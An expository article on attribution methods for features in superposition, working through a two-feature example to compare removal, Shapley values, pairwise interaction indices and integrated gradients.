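# Shapley values and integrated Hessians as attribution methods for features in superposition

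## What is attribution, and what does superposition change?

Attribution, in research on neural networks, means dividing a network's output among the things that produced it. These can be the words of a prompt, components inside the network, or properties of the input that the network has detected, such as "this text is in French". Each one's attribution is a number representing its share of the credit. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is one rule for computing these numbers. Integrated Hessians, a rule based on second derivatives, also gives credit to pairs of items. Both rules need a list of separate items. Such a list is hard to make for large networks because they appear to store more properties than they have dimensions, and the stored properties overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

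### Measuring what a part contributes

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution methods as attempts to measure the causal importance of earlier variables in a computation for later ones. Some of these methods use gradients, while others change or delete a variable and record how the output changes.

Either way, attribution needs a baseline, a set of reference values that stands for the absence of the thing in question. Suppose a network scores the mood of a film review and someone wants to know what the word "superb" contributed. The answer depends on whether the word is replaced with a blank, "adequate" or "dreadful". For quantities inside a network, common baselines are zero and the average over many inputs.

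Given a baseline, the most direct test is removal: set the item to its baseline value, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. This requires a separate run for each item. Removal can also put the network in states that never occurred in training, where it may behave oddly. Sharkey and colleagues note this drawback for perturbation methods in general.

Gradient times input avoids the extra runs. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all inputs. Multiplying an input's gradient by its value estimates how much the output would drop if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact when the output is a straight-line function of the input, but otherwise it can be wrong by any amount.

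Activation patching is a form of removal in which the replacement comes from a second, contrasting input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". A researcher runs the first prompt but replaces one component's activation (the numbers it computes) with its activation on the second prompt, then checks how far the answer moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". A large shift means that the component carries the difference between the countries. Patching a component that carries only what the prompts share, such as the answer being a city, has no effect, however important the component is. The second prompt therefore acts as the baseline and determines which differences the experiment can test.

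Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the component's activation as a, its replacement as a + δ, and the score read from the output as M. Activation patching then measures

M(a + δ) − M(a).

Attribution patching estimates this difference by multiplying δ by the gradient of M at a. If the replacement is zero, δ equals −a, and the estimate is gradient times input with the sign reversed.

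Researchers accept an estimate because it takes much less computation than measuring each effect. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Activation patching needs a separate run for each activation. Attribution patching estimates all their effects with two forward passes and one backward pass, but Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, warn that these estimates can be far from the measured effects.

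### Features that share dimensions

So far the items have been components, which a programmer can point to. Often the more interesting question concerns what the components represent. Each layer of a network passes on a list of numbers, its activation vector, and a single number in that list (a neuron) often responds to several unrelated things. The usual way to make sense of this is to write the activation vector h as a weighted sum:

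h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

Each term corresponds to one feature, a property that the network represents. The coefficient fᵢ is the feature's value on the current input, and is zero when the property is absent. The vector wᵢ is the feature's direction, which is the same for every input.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues worked out this picture in small trained networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They had trouble defining a feature. They considered three definitions and wrote with one in mind, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but warned against becoming attached to it. The weighted sum is also a simplification. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) proposes a version in which a feature may take up several dimensions, in which case a single coefficient and direction no longer describe it.

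Features are in superposition when they outnumber the dimensions of h. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. If slight overlap is acceptable, many more features fit, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with d. Whether a network uses this extra room depends on how often the features occur. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

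In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) define superposition by two conditions: the directions must overlap, and some decoder must be able to recover the coefficients from h to a stated accuracy. They include the second condition because overlap alone is easy to produce by crowding vectors into a small space.

The price of overlap shows up as soon as one tries to read a coefficient. The natural way to read feature i is to take the dot product of h with wᵢ. If all the directions have length 1, the result is

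wᵢ · h = fᵢ + Σ fⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), with the sum running over every other feature j.

The first term is the coefficient we want. The sum is interference, the part of the readout that comes from other features whose directions overlap with wᵢ. Each contributes its coefficient times the cosine of the angle between its direction and wᵢ. Features with a coefficient of zero contribute nothing, so superposition works well for features that are rarely active.

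Two directions in a plane are enough to see it at work:

w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

The directions w₁ and w₂ both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. If both features are active with a coefficient of 1, then h = (1.6, 0.8). Reading h along w₁ gives 1.6, of which 1 comes from feature 1 and 0.6 is interference from feature 2. Reading h along w₂ also gives 1.6, with 1 from feature 2 and 0.6 from feature 1.

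The example uses a large overlap, 0.6, to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Individual overlaps in a wide layer can be much smaller. A lower bound from Shi and colleagues implies that any 100,000 unit-length directions in 1,000 dimensions must include a pair whose overlap is at least about 0.03 in absolute value. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active together.

The pair is also easier than true superposition in one respect, because it has as many dimensions as features. This allows a better readout. The dot product of h with (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, because that vector is perpendicular to w₂. Once features outnumber dimensions, no set of readout vectors can recover every combination of coefficients perfectly. That would need a readout matrix of rank n for n features, but a linear readout from d dimensions has rank at most d. The two features are therefore best treated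 as part of a larger set.

### Estimating the features of a trained network

In the example the directions are given. In a trained network nobody knows them beforehand, and the standard tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activation vectors of the first. In the version that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use, an encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of coefficients z₁, z₂ and so on, none of them negative. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where the dᵢ are learned directions. Training minimises

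‖x − x′‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + …).

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by a constant λ, penalises large coefficients and so drives most of them to zero. A latent is a unit of the autoencoder, with its coefficient and its direction. Researchers hope that latents correspond to features.

That formula does not guarantee that the latents match the true features, because the latents found in training depend on the data as well as on the network. Take the vector (1.6, 0.8) and suppose the learned directions have length 1. Two latents that match the true features rebuild it perfectly, with a penalty of (1 + 1)λ = 2λ. A single latent pointing along (1.6, 0.8) also rebuilds it perfectly, but its penalty is the vector's length times λ, or about 1.79λ. If the two features nearly always occur together, training therefore favours the merged latent, and an attribution computed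 on latents would have one item where the network has two features. If they usually occur apart, the merged latent fits most inputs badly and the separate ones do better.

Results from trained networks give further reason to treat an autoencoder's latents as estimates of the network's features. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers in 2024 replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent autoencoder, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute, so the latents had missed some information that GPT-4 uses. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points also learn different latents, so a list of latents is one of several possible lists of features. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, paired up the latents of such autoencoders on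 two image-processing networks, removed each member of a pair in turn and compared the effects on the network's output. The effects roughly agreed for between 12% and 70% of pairs, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the autoencoder. No pair agreed when Li shuffled the matches, which shows that the latents do pick up something real.

### Removing one of two overlapping features

Suppose, then, that the features are known exactly, as they are in the two-feature example. Attribution still runs into trouble.

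Let the output be the squared length of h, which is 1.6² + 0.8² = 3.2. No real network has so simple an output, but it is smooth, and it is about the plainest function in which overlap makes a difference. The baseline has both coefficients at zero and an output of 0. With feature 1 alone, h is (1, 0) and the output is 1. With feature 2 alone, h is (0.6, 0.8) and the output is again 1. The two separate outputs come to 2, so the remaining 1.2 arises only when both features are present. Multiplying out the square shows where it comes from:

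h · h = f₁² + f₂² + 2 f₁f₂ (w₁ · w₂) = 1 + 1 + 1.2

The last term is an interaction, a part of the output that two features produce only together. For this output, it is twice the overlap. Perpendicular directions would give no interaction, and an overlap of −0.6 would give an interaction of −1.2, making the total output 0.8.

We could measure how much of the 3.2 depends on feature 1 by removing the feature from h, but there are two reasonable ways to remove it. We could subtract what the feature added, f₁w₁, or project out the direction w₁, which deletes everything in h that lies along it.

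| | Vector left | Output | Readout along w₁ | Readout along w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | (1.6, 0.8) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| f₁w₁ subtracted | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| w₁ projected out | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

Subtraction leaves feature 2 intact and gives an output of 1. Projection also removes feature 2's component of 0.6 along w₁, which lowers the output by 0.6² = 0.36, to 0.64. Projection is equivalent to subtracting 1.6 times w₁, where 1.6 is the readout, which includes interference from feature 2, rather than feature 1's true coefficient. The two removals differ by exactly this interference, so they would agree if the directions were perpendicular.

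Elhage and colleagues also note in a footnote that under superposition one cannot simply remove a direction, even a known feature direction. Researchers nonetheless use both operations. Li subtracts each latent's scaled direction from the activations, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removes whole sets of latents the same way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) examines a form of activation patching that changes an activation's projection along a chosen direction, which affects anything with a component along that direction.

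Subtraction produces the vector that the network would have had if f₁ had been zero and everything else the same, which is what most people mean by the absence of a feature. But it requires the coefficient f₁, which in a trained network is an uncertain estimate from an autoencoder. Projection requires only the direction w₁. It also guarantees that a later neuron reading along w₁ receives nothing, whereas after subtraction that neuron still receives 0.6 from feature 2. Projection is therefore the right test of whether the later layers use anything at all along w₁.

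Subtraction has a clear advantage over projection for dividing credit, because removing both features should restore the baseline, and subtracting both does give (0, 0). Projecting out w₁ and then w₂ leaves (−0.384, 0.288), whose squared length is about 0.23, even though no feature remains to account for it. Projecting out the whole plane spanned by the two directions would bring the output to zero, but it would also remove any third feature in that plane.

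Choosing subtraction as the way to remove a feature still does not determine how to divide the output of 3.2 between the two features. Adding either feature to an empty vector raises the output by 1, but adding it when the other is already there raises the output by 2.2, from 1 to 3.2. If each feature is credited with what it produces alone, the attributions sum to 2 and leave out the interaction. If each is credited with the drop in output when it is removed, they sum to 4.4 and count the interaction twice. Gradient times input, applied to the coefficients, is further off because it extends the slope at the full vector all the way down to zero, which assigns 3.2 to each feature and 6.4 in all. The Shapley value produces attributions that sum to 3.2 by averaging over the orders in which the features could be added, and integrated Hessians include an entry for the pair itself. Anyone who uses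 either method on overlapping features has to decide what counts as removing a feature and how to assign the 1.2 from the interaction.

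## How does the Shapley value divide credit among features?

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to determine how much each member of a group should receive from the group's joint earnings. The same rule applies to networks if we treat features as the members and the output as the earnings.

### Setting up the game

A cooperative game consists of n players and a value function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every subset S of the players, called a coalition. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) also requires the empty coalition ∅ to be worth 0. Subtracting v(∅) from every value always achieves this.

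When the players are features, v(S) is the network's output with the features in S at their actual coefficients and all others at their baseline values. With a baseline of zero, absent features leave by subtraction, and the later layers run on the sum of the terms fᵢwᵢ for the features in S alone. The two-feature example, with squared length as the output, has four coalitions:

v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 1, v({1, 2}) = 3.2

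The Shapley value depends on the network only through the value function v, so two networks with the same v receive the same attributions. Representing a feature's absence differently changes v. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the value function as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution, and the baseline is a large part of that choice.

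The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the amount the value rises when i joins. For feature 1 this is 1 or 2.2, depending on whether feature 2 is already present. The Shapley value averages these marginal contributions.

### Averaging over orders

Imagine the players joining one at a time, each receiving its marginal contribution to those already present. The Shapley value φᵢ is player i's average credit over all possible orders:

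φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

The sum runs over the n! orders, and Pᵢ is the set of players that come before i. Two features have only two orders.

| Order | Credit to feature 1 | Credit to feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 2, then 1 | 2.2 | 1 | 3.2 |
| Average | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

Whichever feature comes second gets credit for the whole interaction of 1.2, so averaging over the orders gives each feature half. The credits in any one order add up to the full output, because each step starts at the value where the last one ended. The averaged credits therefore also add up to the full output.

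Many orders place the same players ahead of i. Grouping those orders together gives the coalition form of the formula:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over the coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The factorials count the orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. In a three-player game that Rozemberczki and colleagues work through, player 1 adds 7 to the empty coalition, 7 to {2}, 7 to {3} and 2 to {2, 3}. The weights for these coalitions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so player 1's Shapley value is 16/3, or about 5.33.

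Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". To form the coalition, one first draws its size, with every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, and then draws a coalition of that size from the other players. Drawing from all coalitions with equal probability instead gives the Banzhaf value, and Banzhaf values need not add up to the total. An exact calculation of either value needs v for all 2ⁿ coalitions, which is impossible for a long list of features.

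### The axioms

Averaging over orders sounds reasonable, but so do other rules. The case for the Shapley value rests largely on a theorem that it is the only rule meeting four conditions:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all players. Work on neural networks usually calls this completeness.
- Symmetry: two players that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same attribution.
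- Null player: a player whose marginal contribution is always zero receives zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each player's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.

Shapley originally used three axioms. According to the entry *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, his efficiency axiom applied to any coalition T whose members alone determine the value of every coalition, and required those members to share exactly v(T). This axiom also implies that a null player receives zero, because adding such a player to T leaves the amount to be shared unchanged.

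Each axiom excludes some plausible rule. Crediting each feature only with what it produces alone breaks efficiency in the example, because it leaves out the interaction. Always letting feature 1 join first gives 1 and 2.2, which breaks symmetry. Dividing the output equally among all players gives something to null players. Dividing it equally among all players except the null ones satisfies the first three axioms but breaks additivity. (In the two-feature example equal division also gives 1.6 each, so the example cannot show how it differs from the Shapley value.)

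The proof of uniqueness uses simple games in which a coalition is worth c if it contains every member of some set R, and 0 otherwise. Players outside R are null players, so they receive nothing. The members of R are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them c/|R|. Every game is a sum of games of this kind, with various R and c, so additivity determines the attributions in every game.

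Additivity is the axiom that most needs a defence. It is natural when an output is a sum or difference. For example, it makes the attributions for the difference between two words' scores equal the difference between the two scores' attributions. It is less obvious why a rule for one network should have to agree with its results on every other possible game. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, weakens that objection by showing that the axioms still determine the Shapley value uniquely when applied only to the subgames of v, in which only some of the players take part, and to the games produced by adding and subtracting those subgames.

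### From players to model inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought the theorem to a wide audience in machine learning. Others had already used Shapley values to explain models, but Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing explanation methods shared one form, a constant plus one number for each input that is present:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + …

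Each z′ᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. The attributions must satisfy three properties. Local accuracy requires g to match the model's output on the input under study. Missingness requires an absent input to have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that an input's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same, that input's attribution does not fall. A theorem shows that only the Shapley value satisfies all three.

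As stated, these properties are slightly too weak for that conclusion, because a rule that always adds feature 1 first satisfies all of them and is not the Shapley value. Its attributions of 1 and 2.2 add up to 3.2. Each attribution is a single marginal contribution, so it cannot fall if all of that feature's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Lundberg and Lee build on a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Peyton Young that also assumes symmetry. They treat that assumption as redundant, but the fixed-order rule shows that it is needed.

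They also defined v for models that cannot run with inputs missing. A coalition's value is the model's average output over the possible values of the other inputs, given the inputs in the coalition. They named the resulting attributions SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) values. Features inside a network allow a more direct approach, since setting a feature's coefficient to zero still leaves an activation vector to pass on.

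### What one number per feature hides

Very different games can give each feature a Shapley value of 1.6. If the two directions were perpendicular and each coefficient were √1.6, each feature would produce 1.6 alone, with no interaction. If the coefficients were √2 and the overlap −0.2, each feature would produce 2 alone, and their interaction would reduce the total by 0.8. Both games have the same total of 3.2 and the same Shapley values as the original example. But removing one feature leaves an output of 1 in the original example, 1.6 in the perpendicular case and 2 in the case of negative overlap, so the effect of a removal can't be predicted from the Shapley values.

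The Möbius transform separates these cases. For a coalition S it is

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), with the sum running over every subset T of S.

Game theorists also call a(S) the Harsanyi dividend of S, after the economist John Harsanyi. It is what remains of v(S) after subtracting everything that smaller groups within S account for. In the example, a({1}) = 1, a({2}) = 1 and

a({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅) = 3.2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1.2.

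This is the interaction found by multiplying out the square. The dividends are also the amounts c in the simple games of the uniqueness proof, so the Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the members of its coalition:

φᵢ = Σ a(S) / |S|, with the sum running over every S that contains i.

The Shapley value assigns feature 1 its own 1 plus half of 1.2, for a total of 1.6. For squared length, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its readout, fᵢ(wᵢ · h), for any number of features. Feature 1 has a coefficient of 1, so its readout from h along w₁ is also 1.6.

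The Shapley value splits the contribution of an interaction equally between the features involved, so a feature that has no effect alone can still get a lot of credit. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) uses the function x₁ + x₁x₂² as an example. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a baseline of zero, the output is 5. Feature 1 contributes 1 alone, feature 2 contributes nothing alone, and their interaction contributes the other 4. Splitting that 4 equally gives Shapley values of 3 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2. All of feature 2's credit comes from the interaction, but its Shapley value doesn't show this.

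### Credit for pairs

The full list of dividends includes every interaction, but it has 2ⁿ entries, so most researchers stop at pairs and must decide how to handle interactions among three or more features. Squared length has no such interactions, since multiplying it out produces only single terms and pairs, but other functions in networks do. One example is a neuron that adds up three feature coefficients, subtracts 2, and outputs the result or zero, whichever is larger. If each coefficient is 1 when its feature is present and 0 otherwise, the output is 1 with all three features and 0 with any fewer. The only nonzero dividend is a({1, 2, 3}) = 1, so each feature's Shapley value is 1/3.

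How much of that 1 should each pair get? The usual answers start from the interaction of i and j in the company of a coalition T, which is the discrete version of a second derivative:

Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

For the three-feature neuron, it is 0 when the third feature is absent and 1 when that feature is present. Averaging it over T gives a number for the pair. Two of the three main indices differ in the weights they use for this average.

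For a pair of features i and j, the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens set out in general form in 1999, weights a coalition T of size t by t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!. The same weights come from fusing i and j into a single player, putting the players in random order and taking Δᵢⱼv at the set that comes before the fused player. With three features, the third comes before the fused pair half the time, so each pair gets 1/2. For a single player, the index equals the ordinary Shapley value.

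Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, treat the two players in a pair as separate. They put all n players in random order and average Δᵢⱼv, taken at the set of players that come before both i and j. The third feature comes first in one third of the orders, so each pair gets 1/3. At order two, where the index covers single players and pairs, each single player gets only what it produces alone, which here is 0. The name refers to the Taylor series, where the lower terms depend on derivatives at the starting point and the last term accounts for the remainder.

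*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) starts from another property of the Shapley value. One can approximate a coalition's value by adding up one number for each of its members. If these numbers are fitted across all coalitions by weighted least squares, with suitable weights and an exact fit for the empty and full coalitions, they equal the Shapley values. Faith-Shap keeps those weights and adds a number to the sum for each pair of players in the coalition.

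For the three-feature neuron, the fit assigns a number s to each single player and a number p to each pair. The full coalition contains three players and three pairs, so fitting its value exactly requires 3s + 3p = 1. The predicted value is s for a coalition of one and 2s + p for a coalition of two, while the true value of both is 0. Substituting p = 1/3 − s makes the two errors s and s + 1/3. There are three coalitions of each size, all with the same weight, so the best fit minimises s² + (s + 1/3)², which gives s = −1/6 and p = 1/2. The general formula that Tsai and colleagues derive gives the same numbers.

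| Index at order two | Each single player | Each pair | Sum of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap therefore keep the total, but the Shapley interaction index does not. In general, the Shapley values of the single players already add up to the whole output, so the index's pair terms change the total unless they cancel. In the two-feature example, all three indices give the pair 1.2. The Shapley interaction index also gives each feature 1.6, for a sum of 4.4, while the other two give each feature 1, for a sum of 3.2.

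Faith-Shap's −1/6 offsets pair terms that would otherwise make the fit too high for coalitions of two. This improves the fit. Over the six coalitions of one or two features, the squared errors add up to 1/6 for Faith-Shap and 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor. The negative value does not mean that a feature lowers the output, since adding a feature never lowers it in this game.

Dhamdhere and colleagues argue for their index with a similar function, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, in which each variable is 0 or 1. They expect each input to get 1 and each pair c/3, as their index gives. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, or 3c/2 in all, which overstates the three-way term by half. Subtracting half of each pair's number from the Shapley value of each input in the pair restores the total. Dhamdhere and colleagues say that this leaves 1 − c/3 per input, but their formula gives 1 − c/6, the only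 figure that produces the correct total. This correction weakens their objection but doesn't remove it, since an input that adds 1 on its own still gets a negative number when c is above 6.

Their other example is a majority vote among three players, worth 1 if at least two are present. The Shapley interaction index gives every pair zero, which they find implausible for a game in which nobody achieves anything alone. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. Faith-Shap, which uses a least-squares fit like the one above, also gives each pair zero, and it gives each player 1/3. The pairs get zero because two opposite interactions cancel. Two players have an interaction of 1 when the third is absent and −1 when the third is present, since either of them is then enough to win the vote.

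Tsai and colleagues give a counterexample to the Shapley-Taylor index. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the output, and each pair present subtracts 0.1 because some pairs fail to cooperate. The full group has 55 pairs, so it produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Someone working alone produces nothing, so Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and spreads the 5.5 over the 55 pairs, or 0.1 each. These positive values imply that pairs help each other, but outside the smallest groups they interfere with each other. Faith-Shap gives about 0.95 to each person and −0.091 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.1 used to define the task.

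I would choose between Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap by purpose. Shapley-Taylor's single-player numbers are easy to interpret, since each is the output of that feature alone, but they ignore every larger coalition. Faith-Shap accounts for all coalitions and suits estimating the output after removing several features, but its single-player numbers are harder to interpret. Baniecki and colleagues show that, with either method, adding half of each pair's number to each of its members recovers the ordinary Shapley values. For the three-feature neuron, this gives 0 + 1/3 = 1/3 with Shapley-Taylor and −1/6 + 1/2 = 1/3 with Faith-Shap.

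Pair indices can also pick out recognisable patterns, such as negation, in a trained network. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a network that scores the sentiment of film reviews, treating words as players and replacing absent words with zero vectors. In a review saying that fans of whodunits "won't be disappointed", the interaction that captured the negation was 0.778 of the total change in score. They could not run the exact calculation over whole reviews, so they first selected a few influential words with integrated gradients and looked for interactions only among those.

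### Neurons, experts and filters as players

Internal parts of a network can be players, just as words can. This requires a list of parts, a way to disable any subset of them, and an output to measure. The parts can be single neurons, attention heads or channels. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) use this approach, called multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. They remove or deactivate many combinations of units and estimate each unit's average marginal contribution.

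Removing combinations of neurons matters because neurons can be redundant. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to produce an output of 1. Removing only one changes nothing, so testing single removals would give both neurons zero credit. Their Shapley values are 1/2 each, and the dividend of the pair is −1.

Dixit and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with a penalty on large weights and some without. In networks with 200 hidden neurons, they removed the 40 with the highest Shapley values. Accuracy fell to chance in the penalised networks but only to 50% in the unpenalised ones. Removing the other 160 did not reduce accuracy in the penalised networks and reduced it slightly in the unpenalised ones. The penalties had made the networks rely on a few neurons, several of which contributed to many digits. Weight size was an unreliable guide to a neuron's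 importance, since it barely correlated with the Shapley value in unpenalised networks with about 50 hidden neurons.

They then studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers, each containing eight subnetworks called experts and a router that selects among them for each token. They treated the 256 experts as the players. The tasks were arithmetic on large numbers, identifying the language of a sentence, and naming the capitals of 20 countries. Experts in the first six layers mattered for largely the same tasks, while later ones were more specialised. Removing one expert near the input cut average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven in its layer made no significant difference.

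As a check, the researchers ranked experts by their contribution to arithmetic, then removed them while the model solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K, a standard test set. The model's accuracy was about 65% before any removals. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by only 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked expert. Removing the top 40 brought it to zero. The ranking therefore carried over from simple sums to word problems. Because it gives each expert only one score, it can't be used to tell whether those 40 experts each do something essential or depend on one another.

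The last network generated images of faces, and the players were its 1,987 filters. Dixit and colleagues computed each filter's Shapley value separately for every pixel, producing a map of where that filter contributes. Filters in the first layer affected whole facial features, and those in later layers affected edges and textures, the reverse of the usual order in image classifiers.

None of these players is a feature in the sense of a direction with a coefficient. A neuron may take part in many features, and its Shapley value then combines its contributions through all of them. In the two-feature example, the activation vector is (1.6, 0.8). If the players are the two neurons instead of the two features, the first neuron alone produces 1.6² = 2.56 and the second 0.8² = 0.64. These add up to the full output of 3.2, so the neurons have no interaction and their Shapley values are 2.56 and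 0.64. With the features as players, the same network, input and output gave attributions of 1.6 and 1.6 and an interaction of 1.2. Neurons correspond to perpendicular directions and the two features do not, so for this output only the features interact.

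## How do integrated gradients and integrated Hessians divide credit?

The Shapley value depends only on the model's outputs when each feature is either fully present or fully absent. Integrated gradients instead moves all the features together through the values in between, from their baselines to their actual values, and credits each one according to how steeply the output depends on it along the way. Integrated Hessians applies the same procedure again to each feature's credit, which divides that credit into amounts for pairs of features.

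### From one gradient to a path of gradients

In the two-feature example, gradient times input gave each feature 3.2, twice its Shapley value. It can also give too little credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, even though x alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

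Integrated gradients, the method they propose, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(b + α(x − b)) dα

F is the network's output, and ∂ᵢF is its derivative with respect to xᵢ, which can be a pixel or a feature's coefficient. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the flat-topped function, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance from baseline to input, which is 2, gives x the full credit of 1.

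Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) be the output at the point b + α(x − b). By the chain rule, its derivative is

g′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∂ᵢF(b + α(x − b)).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(b), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions.

In the two-feature example, the squared length is F = f₁² + f₂² + 1.2f₁f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the coefficients. Its derivative with respect to f₁ is 2f₁ + 1.2f₂. At a fraction α of the way along the path, both coefficients equal α, so the derivative is 3.2α, which averages 1.6 over the path. Each feature therefore gets 1.6, the same as its Shapley value. The two methods agree on any output that contains only linear terms, squares and products of two features, because both split such products equally, but they can differ on more complicated outputs.

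### Why a straight line?

The proof of completeness works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, so completeness alone doesn't justify the straight one. Sundararajan and colleagues call attribution along any such path a path method. They cite Eric Friedman's theorem that only path methods combine completeness with three other properties: linearity, zero credit for an input that the output does not depend on, and equal results for two networks that compute the same function. *Interpretability*, a blog post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, states the theorem more carefully by including weighted averages of path methods, which also have these properties.

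The Shapley value is one of these averages. Each order of the players corresponds to a path that moves one input at a time along the edges of a box. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with the same role and the same values. The Shapley value also gives such inputs equal credit, so symmetry is not a reason to prefer either method.

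Integrated gradients and the Shapley value disagree on min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. On the edge paths, whichever input moves second raises the output from 0 to 1, so the Shapley value is 1/2 for each. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

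The example does show an awkward property of the straight line, which is that increasing an input can reduce its attribution even when the output rises. Suppose x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.9. The output is 0.9, and integrated gradients credits all of it to x₂. If x₂ rises to 1.1, the output rises to 1, but integrated gradients credits all of it to x₁. The attribution to x₂ therefore falls from 0.9 to 0, while its Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

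Apollo Research gives an argument for the straight-line path that is specific to hidden layers. An activation vector has no preferred set of axes, so one can rotate them until a single axis points along the vector. That coordinate is then the only nonzero one, so it should receive all the credit. A path that leaves the straight line would make other coordinates nonzero along the way and, for some outputs, give them credit. But the argument concerns perpendicular axes, and feature directions in superposition are not perpendicular. The post also leaves the choice of baseline open. One commenter rejected the aim of completeness, doubting that any sensible method could achieve it.

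### Cutting the players into pieces

Integrated gradients is a kind of Shapley value for players that can join gradually. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed the idea in 1974 for games with a continuum of players, and economists adopted it to share the cost of a project among its users. We can derive it by cutting each feature into k equal pieces and treating each piece as a player. A feature's attribution is the sum of the Shapley values of its pieces. As k grows, a random order mixes the pieces more evenly, so all the features rise at nearly the same rate. In the limit, they follow the straight line that integrated gradients uses.

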